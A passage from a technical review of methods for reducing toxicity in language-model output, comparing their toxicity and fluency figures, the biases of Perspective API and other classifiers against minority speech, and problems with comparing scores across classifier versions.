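| SASA | β = 500 | 0.267 | 0.236 | 15.40 |

SASA matches the lowest toxicity of self-debiasing with much less damage to fluency. How it compares with RAD depends on the model. On GPT-2 Large, RAD at its strongest setting produces less toxic and more fluent text than SASA at β = 50. On Llama-2 7B with the same prompts, SASA is slightly better on both measures, with a toxicity probability of 0.447 and a perplexity of 7.20, against 0.499 and 7.33 for RAD. Ko and colleagues note that SASA depends on how well the model's own representations separate toxic from non-toxic text, which would explain why it does better on the larger model.

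On non-toxic prompts, SASA lowered the toxicity probability of Llama-2 7B from 0.190 to 0.021, and RAD lowered it to 0.027. RAD's output was again more fluent, with a perplexity of 6.41 against 7.59 for SASA. For GPT-2 Large, SASA lowered the toxicity probability from 0.191 to 0.008, and RAD lowered it to 0.012.

SASA was most effective on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to be inoffensive. That training still left it with a toxicity probability of 0.892 on the challenging prompts, which SASA lowered to 0.171. The researchers suggest that post-training makes toxicity easier to recognise in a model's representations. They give no perplexity for this model, so SASA's effect on its fluency is unknown.

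Some of the remaining failures have little to do with the quality of the score. Given a sentence about automated voices "that don't give a", SASA still let Llama-2 complete the idiom with a swearword, probably because no other word fits. Adding a list of 403 banned words reduced the toxicity probability of Llama-2 with SASA from 0.447 to 0.080, but raised the perplexity from 7.20 to 19.66. When the context calls for a swearword, a ban works but makes the sentence much less fluent. A word list alone had achieved very little on non-toxic prompts, where swearwords are already rare.

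### Why scoring the next token is short-sighted

RAD and SASA score the text only up to and including the candidate token. They can therefore favour a harmless word that leads to an insult three words later, when every plausible continuation may be bad. DExperts is less prone to this problem because its anti-expert favours words that tend to precede abuse, as in the example of "her". FUDGE also accounts for later words, by learning how often each opening leads to toxic text, but it needs a new classifier for every attribute.

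These methods approximate the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic, averaged over everything the model might write next. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of 20 tokens. No program can add up that many, and sampling enough of them at every step would take far too long.

A simpler model makes the sum manageable. A hidden Markov model describes text with a fixed number of hidden states. At each position it moves from one state to another with certain probabilities and then draws a token from the new state's own list of word probabilities. The next state depends only on the current one, so the program can work backwards from the end of the text:

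clean(state, n) = sum over next states of P(next state | state) × P(harmless token | next state) × clean(next state, n − 1)

Here clean(state, n) is the probability that the next n tokens are all harmless, and clean(state, 0) is 1. Take a model with only two states. The "calm" state produces a toxic token 0.1% of the time and the "hostile" state 10% of the time. From calm, the text stays calm with probability 98%. From hostile, it stays hostile with probability 80%. The chance that the next token is harmless is then

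- from calm: 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.997
- from hostile: 0.2 × 0.999 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.920

Putting these two values back into the formula gives the chances for two tokens, and after 20 rounds they are 0.87 and 0.64. Suppose two candidate words are equally likely and equally harmless, but the first leaves the text calm and the second leaves it hostile. Scoring only the candidates would leave each at 50%. Looking one token ahead changes their probabilities to 52% and 48%, and looking 20 tokens ahead changes them to 58% and 42%.

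### TRACE and LTLA

TRACE, a 2025 method, steers a language model with forecasts of this kind. Its hidden Markov model learns to imitate the language model from text that the language model generated. The forecasts for each state don't depend on the prompt, so TRACE computes them once and looks them up during generation. A new attribute requires a new classifier but not a new hidden Markov model.

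The approach is limited because all information about the context has to pass through the choice of a state. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states. With the 4,096 states they typically use for GPT-2, the limit is 12 bits. In practice, an ordinary hidden Markov model conveys even less. Its predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one" were almost identical, although "season" naturally continues only the first.

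Yidou-Weng and colleagues' own method, LTLA, uses the language model to encode the context. GPT-2 already computes a representation of the text for its own prediction, and a single added layer converts this into a probability for each hidden state. The hidden Markov model is then used only to forecast the text that follows. One update per token covers all candidates, so GPT-2 doesn't have to be run separately for each. The researchers report that this lowered perplexity by 10 to 15% compared with ordinary hidden Markov models, with by far the largest gain on the first few tokens after the context.

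The better forecasts made little difference to toxicity:

| GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 |

If all prompts carry equal risk, a toxicity probability of 0.015 corresponds to about one toxic continuation in 1,650, compared with one in 86 without steering. The paper's main text calls the 0.015 an average or maximum toxicity, but its full results table identifies it as the probability. The variety of the output hardly changed. In continuations of 1,000 tokens, with forecasts reaching 128 tokens ahead, the method lowered the toxicity probability from 0.226 to 0.006 without any loss of fluency.

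These figures are very low, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the paper does not specify whether the prompts were toxic, and untreated GPT-2's score of 0.254 suggests that most were not. Second, the method's classifier is crude. The backward calculation works only if a text's toxicity is a combination of separate scores for its tokens, so the classifier amounts to a weighted word list. It cannot distinguish "idiot" used as an insult from "idiot" in "idiot light", and it would miss an insult made of ordinary words. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained this classifier on Perspective scores and then graded the output with Perspective, which itself depends heavily on swearwords, so the test probably misses some of the same toxicity as the method.

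Yidou-Weng and colleagues also applied LTLA to Qwen2-VL 2B, a small model that describes images, and tested it on a collection of hateful memes. LTLA reduced maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while an instruction to avoid hateful language reduced it to 0.224. With LTLA, perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56, a much larger relative increase than for GPT-2.

### Contrasts and corrections inside the model

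Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, look for the reference distribution in the model's own layers. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, 32 in Llama-2 7B, and normally computes its logits from the last one. Applying the same final calculation to an earlier layer gives that layer's own prediction of the next token. DSCD uses three such predictions:

- The "toxic" layer is the one in which the model's activations for a safe and an unsafe answer differ most.
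- The "safety" layer is the one whose prediction differs most from that of the toxic layer.
- The "hallucination" layer is the one whose prediction differs most from that of the last layer.

The program adds the toxic and hallucination layers' predictions and subtracts the safety layer's. It then considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, and favours those that are more likely under the last layer than under this combination. A faster version fixes the toxic layer in advance, for example at layer 28 for Llama-2 7B Chat, so it doesn't need a safe and an unsafe answer to every request.

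The main test measured how often models avoided unsafe answers to adversarial requests, not their toxicity scores. Dong and colleagues used four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The slower version raised the average share of safe answers across five kinds of request from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama-2 7B Chat and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2 7B Instruct. A fluency score based on short word sequences fell from 7.33 to 6.87 for Llama-2 and from 7.82 to 7.49 for Qwen2. A rival method that edits the model's parameters reached 95.2% safe answers on Llama-2 7B Chat, with a fluency score of 5.85. Contrasting layers is a fairly weak defence by itself, though adding it to the edited model raised the share of safe answers to 98.8%.

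*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes activations before the model computes any logits, like the activation steering in Li and colleagues' experiments with 4chan posts. Li and colleagues selected attention heads by how accurately a probe could detect toxicity in them. Wang, Chen and colleagues object that a head can correlate with toxicity without causing it. For example, a head may track a topic that is common in toxic texts. *CausalDetox* therefore ranks heads by an estimate of the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", the chance that the output would be toxic if the head had a given feature and would not be toxic otherwise. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so the method calculates a lower bound on this probability after correcting for influences that all the heads share.

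The program then moves the selected heads' activations along the average difference between toxic sentences and harmless paraphrases of them. A local version averages only over the examples most similar to the current input, since a slur and a veiled threat may need different corrections. Wang and colleagues report that the method reduces toxicity by up to 5.34% more than comparable methods, preserves fluency, and selects heads seven times faster. The 5.34% is the best case, so the typical advantage is smaller. Choosing heads more carefully seems to refine activation steering without greatly changing what it can achieve.

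### Computing time, access and model size

The researchers timed most of these methods against plain generation on the same hardware.

| Method | Source of the adjustment | Largest model in these tests | Time relative to plain generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Two further language models | GPT-2 Large | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| RAD | Reward model | Llama-2 7B | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| SASA | Boundary in the model's representations | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.1 to 1.4 |
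| LTLA | Hidden Markov model | Qwen2-VL 2B | 1.14 |
| DSCD, faster version | The model's own layers | Three types of 7B model | 0.86 to 1.16 |

The figures for DExperts, LTLA and the low end of RAD and SASA come from different base models, so small differences between rows mean little. RAD's times are too high because Ko and colleagues ran it without the stored calculations that make it efficient. DSCD's range includes two measurements of the same model, one 14% faster than plain generation and the other 6% slower. LTLA's low running time excludes preparation, in which Yidou-Weng and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 10 million training sequences.

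DExperts and RAD need only the base model's output probabilities, so an outside developer can use these methods if the provider reveals enough of those probabilities. SASA, LTLA, DSCD and CausalDetox need the model's internal activations, so they can be used only on open models or by the companies that run closed ones. DExperts also requires all three of its models to share a vocabulary, because it combines their logits token by token.

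Niu and colleagues tested the largest models, applying DetoxiGen to Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It reduced toxicity at every size with little loss of quality. Pairing the 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter toxic reference model, which would add little to the total running time, gave the highest toxicity of all the Llama-2 pairings. In DExperts, by contrast, the smallest reference models worked as well as the largest. This is probably because DExperts compares two small models with each other, so their lack of ability cancels out, whereas DetoxiGen compares a small model directly with a large one, and part of the difference between them is unrelated to toxicity.

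## Errors of toxicity classifiers and their effect on minority speech

Every remedy so far needs a way to tell toxic text from harmless text. Most of this research uses Perspective API or a classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw collected and had people label. Researchers usually evaluate the results with Perspective too. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

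When the same classifier filters the training data and grades the model's output, its errors can look like progress. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 open insults, 10 veiled insults that the classifier misses, and 10 harmless sentences with the word "gay" that it scores as toxic. The measured count is 30. If the developer filters the training data with this classifier, and the only change is that the new model stops writing about gay people, the count falls to 20. Measured toxicity has dropped by a third, but the model produces as many insults as before. The veiled insults appear in neither count, and the filter also missed similar ones in the training data.

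The overlap is sometimes less direct. Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on human labels from Jigsaw's comment collection, although Hartmann and colleagues list it among the methods trained on Perspective scores. The BERT classifier in DeepMind's output filter was also trained on Jigsaw's collection. A classifier separate from Perspective avoids some of Perspective's own errors but probably shares those that come from the annotators.

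### What human raters made of high scores

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgments. They selected 300 continuations per model, oversampling those with high scores and weighting the results to correct for this. At least three annotators judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

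On average, human ratings of toxicity fell along with the Perspective scores, so the remedies did make the text less toxic to readers. The ratings and scores disagreed mainly on the outputs that still scored high. After strong detoxification, raters judged most outputs that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, and many of these mentioned a minority identity. Of the outputs from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

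The share of false alarms can grow even if the classifier gets no worse. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's technical documentation describes scores normalised to a collection in which half the texts are toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, and nothing else differs, the odds become

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.08

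which is a probability of about 7.5%. The usual reading of 0.8, that eight readers in ten would object, would then hold only for the balanced collection. The cleaner a model gets, the less a high score tells you about any one of its outputs.

Some of the disagreement between human raters and Perspective comes from how the tests are set up. Cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can leave part of a word, such as "ass", which a classifier may score as toxic. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters longer texts without unfinished sentences and found that agreement with Perspective tended to rise with length. The raters also saw the prompt, while Perspective scored only the continuation.

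Classifier errors make small differences between low toxicity scores hard to interpret. For example, LTLA's toxicity probability of 0.015 and TRACE's 0.016 are too close to rank the two methods, since false alarms could easily account for more than the difference. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering such scores further would make people judge the text less toxic, and warn that it might only worsen the side effects.

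### Text about minorities

Filtering raises the loss on most text, but Welbl and colleagues found that the increase is uneven. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, their unfiltered model had practically the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Filtering also raised the loss more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The increase was largest for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them better than text about European Americans (a loss of 3.46 against 3.68).

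A rejection filter can suppress a whole subject with hardly any rise in loss, so equal gaps would not have shown that the filter was fair, though unequal gaps are better evidence of a problem.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with methods applied to an already trained model. They applied PPLM, GeDi and further training on clean text (DAPT) to the medium-sized GPT-2 and measured perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English, the comparison dialect, and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

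They trace this to the labelled comments. Many toxic comments target minorities, so words for these groups are more common in toxic text. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, and a group's name appears in 5% of the toxic comments and 1% of the harmless ones. Among the comments with that name, the toxic share is

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 36%

A classifier that relies on a minority group's name and ignores the rest of the sentence will overrate the toxicity of harmless mentions of that group. Annotators can also add bias, because people unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse.

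### Text in African-American English

Language models predict African-American English poorly even without filtering. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in this dialect. The unfiltered model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English, compared with 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English. It therefore gave a typical token in the African-American English tweets a little under half the probability it gave one in the White-aligned tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

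The researchers also used the tweets as prompts. The table compares Perspective's rating of the continuations with the average human rating, where 0 is not toxic and 1 is toxic. The human ratings come from 100 samples per row.

| Model | Dialect of prompt | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Human rating (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 (0.04) |
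| No filter | White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictest filter | African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Strictest filter | White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of prompts in African-American English, both before and after filtering, but human annotators found about the same amount of toxicity in both dialects. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference of several points, but the human ratings show no sign of the gap in Perspective's scores. The annotators' instructions also lacked the reminders about race and dialect that other researchers have used to reduce racial bias, and any such bias would presumably have raised the toxicity ratings for continuations in African-American English.

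Xu and colleagues tested paired tweets that express the same content in both dialects, which rules out differences in subject as an explanation. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions without steering, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest GeDi setting they report.

The gap probably grows so quickly because a high steering strength w magnifies small differences between scores. Suppose a dialect spelling scores 0.4 and the standard spelling 0.6. The dialect spelling loses a third of its probability relative to the standard one at w = 1, but more than 98% at w = 10, because (0.4 / 0.6)^10 is about 0.017. A setting strong enough to stop insults can therefore also make ordinary dialect words very unlikely to appear in the output.

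Perplexity exaggerates the damage, since a few tokens with almost no probability can dominate it. Xu and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare the methods' continuations with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They added a fourth method, a filter that picks the least toxic of ten drafts. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English, and every method tended to change the subject. GeDi, which produced one continuation that read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u", was preferred for staying on topic only half as often after prompts in African-American English as after prompts in White-aligned English.

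Some of the loss of quality comes instead from training the steering classifiers on online comments when the prompts were tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch hurts the results in both dialects. It could have hurt one more than the other, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the gap comes from biased labels.

### Filters and guardrails in 2026

More recent systems show related problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and outputs in deployed systems. The filters were a list of slurs, the word list used for C4, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The audit did not include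 Perspective.

The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, while the slur list flagged them slightly less often. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but the classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%.

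Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that the C4 list would delete three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Within this set, however, the C4 list and the guardrails treated groups very differently. For mentions of Central Americans, the word list was far more indiscriminate than either trained filter.

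Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and judged whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by filters and 91.3% of the text flagged by guardrails. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures don't estimate how often the systems are wrong in general. The guardrails also flag more than toxicity, such as breaches of privacy, and normally screen conversations rather than training text. Still, the figures suggest that a flag alone is a poor reason to delete a sentence.

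### Would better classifiers help?

Welbl and colleagues argue that the harm to minorities may be avoidable, particularly if classifiers become less biased. Their human ratings, broken down by dialect, give this some support. If people see no difference in toxicity where Perspective's scores differ, a classifier closer to human judgement should penalise minority dialects less.

A classifier's scores can also change a lot between versions. Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to reduce such errors. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. Some of these changes were obvious corrections, like the sentence about arthropods. But without human labels for all the prompts, it isn't clear how many were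 corrected false alarms and how many were insults the newer version missed.

A direct test would detoxify the same model once with a more biased classifier and once with a less biased one, then compare the effects on minority text. Neither Welbl and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues did this. Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation, which costs more, and training methods that correct for biased data, though they describe these methods as still far from perfect.

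Even a perfect filter would change how often a minority is mentioned in a model's training data. In the example above, 1.4% of all comments contain the group's name. Deleting every toxic comment lowers this to 1%, because the name is more common in abuse. All the harmless mentions would remain, and losing only the insults would do much less harm than losing ordinary writing by and about the group's members.

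Perspective's errors vary by language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that it rates German text as more toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A developer who filtered a multilingual collection at a single threshold could therefore delete harmless German text and keep abusive Hindi text.

### Old and new scores in one table

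Retraining may have corrected some errors, but Jigsaw did not announce every update to Perspective or provide version numbers that researchers could cite. When the HELM benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models then in it. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place without any change to its text.

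Comparisons between detoxification methods have the same problem. UDDIA, a 2022 method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, which its paper compared with figures taken from the 2021 DExperts paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs months later and got 0.236. When they rescored the older methods too, UDDIA looked worse relative to them than its paper had suggested.

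The GPT-2 Large results that Yidou-Weng and colleagues report for LTLA contain a similar mixture. The next table compares the toxicity probabilities in these results with those in the 2021 DExperts paper.

| Method | LTLA paper (2026) | DExperts paper (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.254 | 0.520 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 0.128 |
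| LTLA | 0.015 | not tested |

The four older methods have identical figures in the 2021 and 2026 columns, but the figure for untreated GPT-2 is half as large in the 2026 column. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which has the same rows, states that most of its comparison results come from earlier work. The LTLA paper therefore almost certainly compares a new measurement of GPT-2 with old measurements of the other methods. In the 2026 column alone, PPLM appears to double GPT-2's toxicity and DAPT appears to increase it, but the 2021 column supports neither conclusion.

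Changes to Perspective most likely explain the lower baseline, although a different selection of prompts could have contributed. The drop from 0.254 to 0.015 is meaningful if Yidou-Weng and colleagues scored both with the same version of Perspective, but comparing 0.015 with DExperts' 0.128 is unreliable. LTLA may well be better, since it reduced its baseline by a factor of 17, compared with 4 for DExperts, but confirming this would require scoring both methods' outputs together.

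### The closure of Perspective

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and the date of scoring, and that anyone who compares methods rescore all the outputs at once. Rescoring with Perspective will be possible only until December 31, 2026, when the service closes. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind as the reason, and will not help users move to another one.

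Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but the scores don't cover the output of future models. To compare a new remedy with DExperts, researchers will have to find or regenerate the DExperts outputs and score both sets of outputs with a different classifier.

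In their assessment, Perspective was never fit for the central role it had in research. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but its annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason alone. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A training-data filter that used it would therefore score a long page only on its opening, unless the developer split the page up first.

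Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective with fixed versions, open training data, a stated definition of what it measures, and independence from the companies whose models it is used to evaluate. They have not tested whether such a classifier would make fewer errors. They also point out that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective's failures than its competitors did about their own tools, so the long list of known faults doesn't show that Perspective is worse than the alternatives.

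Those alternatives have related weaknesses. Detoxify, the open classifier that Korbak and colleagues used, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI can change the latest model in its moderation service without changing the model's name. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of Llama Guard, but its definition of harm is part of the prompt, so two teams can use the same copy and still measure different things.

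## Results when the prompt is already toxic, and why the remedies weaken

Most of the results so far come from non-toxic prompts. Every remedy that researchers have tested on both kinds of prompt leaves more toxic text after a toxic prompt than after a non-toxic one. It is less clear how much the remedies themselves weaken, partly because the usual measure exaggerates the difference.

### Treated GPT-2 on both kinds of prompt

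Gehman and colleagues reported results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. They tested the methods from the earlier sections as well as vocabulary shifting, which learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic or non-toxic text and raises the logits of non-toxic tokens by a fixed amount, regardless of context. The percentages show how much each method reduced the probability of toxicity relative to the untreated model.

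| GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Reduction, toxic prompts | Reduction, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.48 | | |
| Further training on clean text (DAPT) | 0.59 | 0.23 | 33% | 52% |
| Non-toxic tag (ATCON) | 0.84 | 0.44 | 5% | 8% |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | 8% | 10% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 9% | 19% |
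| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 | 44% | 65% |

All five methods achieved a smaller percentage reduction on toxic prompts than on nontoxic ones. PPLM looks best, but its figures come from 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If all prompts of the same kind carry the same risk, 25 continuations would have given 0.81 on toxic prompts and 0.37 on nontoxic ones, which are reductions of 8% and 23%.

The prompt often affected toxicity more than the treatment did. GPT-2 with DAPT was more toxic after a toxic prompt (0.59) than untreated GPT-2 after a non-toxic one (0.48). Gehman and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-2 further on toxic documents. This copy reached 0.77 on non-toxic prompts, while ordinary GPT-2 reached 0.88 on toxic prompts, so a toxic prompt of about a dozen tokens had more effect than the further training.

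### DeepMind's filters on toxic prompts

Welbl and colleagues got much further on toxic prompts with their 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Model trained on C4 | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training filter, threshold 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter, threshold 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
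| Training filter, threshold 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output rejection | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest training filter and output rejection | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Rejection was also less effective on toxic prompts, lowering the toxicity probability by 64%, compared with 89% on non-toxic ones. Still, combining rejection with the strictest filter brought the model's toxicity probability after a toxic prompt down to 0.08, half of what the untreated model produced with no prompt (0.16).

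Data filtering and rejection probably work well together because rejection returns a toxic text only when all four drafts are toxic, and a model trained on filtered text produces fewer toxic drafts. Adding PPLM did not change the 0.08. PPLM alone did poorly, and its 0.76 suggests that the 0.49 in the earlier study was lower in large part because that study used fewer continuations.

### Which prompts later researchers used

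Much of the later research left out toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues tested the toxicity of DExperts only on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, because they were interested in users who receive harmful text unexpectedly. Ko and colleagues note that earlier detoxification work, including GeDi and RAD, mainly used non-toxic prompts. The DetoxiGen results in the section on reweighting also come from non-toxic prompts.

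NVIDIA's results for labels in the training data combine toxic and non-toxic prompts, but they still give a rough upper limit for toxic prompts alone. With a written non-toxic label, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a toxicity probability of 0.14 over the whole test set, in which about 22% of prompts are toxic. Even if all the toxic output followed those prompts, their toxicity probability could be at most 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64. GPT-2 with the ATCON tag reached 0.84 after toxic prompts. The two studies used different models and different versions of Perspective, but the gap suggests that using labels from the start of training also helps after a toxic prompt.

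Other researchers did include toxic prompts. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) reports toxic prompts in its main results and non-toxic ones in an appendix. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) trained two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, either to answer hate speech with counter-arguments or, through reinforcement learning, to avoid it. It counted toxic completions separately for toxic prompts.

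*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) reports the best result on toxic prompts. In training, the small GPT-2 continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, including toxic ones. A BERT classifier scored the continuations, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of those with good scores. The test used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts held out of training, with 20 continuations each. Toxicity probability fell from 0.70 to 0.04 on toxic prompts and from 0.23 to 0.005 on non-toxic ones. Unlike the methods in the first table, this one trained the model on the same kind of prompts it was tested on.

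### A test on the hardest prompts

The newest test, in Saglam and Kalogerias's *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), uses only the "challenging" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. It compares their own method, TIDE, with several older methods on GPT-2 Large. They rescored all the methods, so the comparison doesn't mix old and new scores as many earlier ones do. "Toxic rate" is the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations is toxic.

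| GPT-2 Large | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 5.53 |

DExperts and SASA hardly helped, partly because of how Saglam and Kalogerias sampled. They used a temperature of 0.1, which means dividing every logit by 0.1 before softmax, so two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up with 98% and 2%. They attribute SASA's failure to these lopsided probabilities, which its adjustment can't shift far enough. DExperts may have a related problem, because it only reweights the tokens that survive nucleus sampling, and a 90% nucleus would contain only the 98% token. The table therefore shows that DExperts can fail on toxic prompts, but not how well it works at ordinary temperatures.

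TIDE changes the prompt instead of the logits. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. TIDE adds small random changes to the prompt's embeddings, generates a continuation for each version and has Perspective score it. It then estimates which direction lowers the score:

direction = average of (score with the change − score without it) / μ × change

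where μ is the size of the changes. The program moves the embeddings a step against this direction and repeats, stopping as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5. It needed about three steps per prompt on average. When the researchers converted the altered embeddings back into tokens, they always got the original prompt, so the readable text had not changed.

TIDE's toxic rate of 0.003 is impressive, but it partly follows from the method's stopping rule. TIDE stops when Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and the toxic rate counts scores above 0.5 from the same classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias also checked the output with Detoxify, and TIDE was still less toxic than the other methods at a similar perplexity. RAD had a slightly lower average maximum toxicity (0.134 against 0.156), but its perplexity was higher. The comparison doesn't include plain rejection with the same number of scored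 drafts, which would show how much the changes to the embeddings contribute.

### How much of the weakening comes from the measure

As the first section explained, toxicity probability changes little near the top of its range. A remedy that halves the share of toxic continuations for every prompt would therefore look much weaker on toxic prompts. Halving that share from 20% to 10% lowers toxicity probability only from 99.6% to 93%, while halving it from 2% to 1% lowers toxicity probability from 40% to 22%.

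The next table shows how much each remedy lowers q, the share of single continuations that are toxic, again assuming that all prompts of one kind carry the same risk. The figures for RAD and SASA are for their strongest setting, and those in the "toxic" column come from the challenging prompts.

| Model and remedy | Reduction in q, toxic prompts | Reduction in q, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
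| GPT-2, DAPT | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-2, non-toxic tag | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-2, word filter | 21% | 14% |
| C4 model, strictest training filter | 73% | 68% |
| C4 model, PPLM | 29% | 50% |
| C4 model, output rejection | 81% | 91% |
| Llama-2 7B, RAD | 80% | 87% |
| Llama-2 7B, SASA | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-2, reinforcement learning | 97% | 98% |

DAPT, filtered training data and reinforcement learning, which all change the model's parameters, work about as well on toxic prompts as on non-toxic ones. The word filter works better on toxic prompts, presumably because they lead to more swearwords. PPLM, rejection, RAD and SASA, which leave the parameters unchanged, lose some of their effect on toxic prompts.

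This calculation is only rough, because prompts of the same kind differ a lot in risk, which can bias the result either way. If a remedy halves the toxic share from 50% to 25% for the worst prompts, they will still almost always produce at least one toxic continuation in 25, so the toxicity probability barely changes. A different remedy might fix only the prompts that rarely lead to toxic text, and the toxicity probability would fall although most of the toxic text remained. Expected maximum toxicity gives some support to the smaller estimate of the weakening. DAPT lowered it by 24% on toxic prompts (from 0.75 to 0.57) and by 27% on non-toxic ones (from 0.51 to 0.37).

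The amount of toxic text that remains is less ambiguous. On the same assumption, GPT-2 with DAPT writes toxic text in 3.5% of its continuations of toxic prompts, compared with 1.0% for non-toxic prompts. A developer whose users often enter abusive text will therefore see more toxic output, even if the remedy reduces it by the same proportion for both kinds of prompt.

### How closely models follow a toxic prompt

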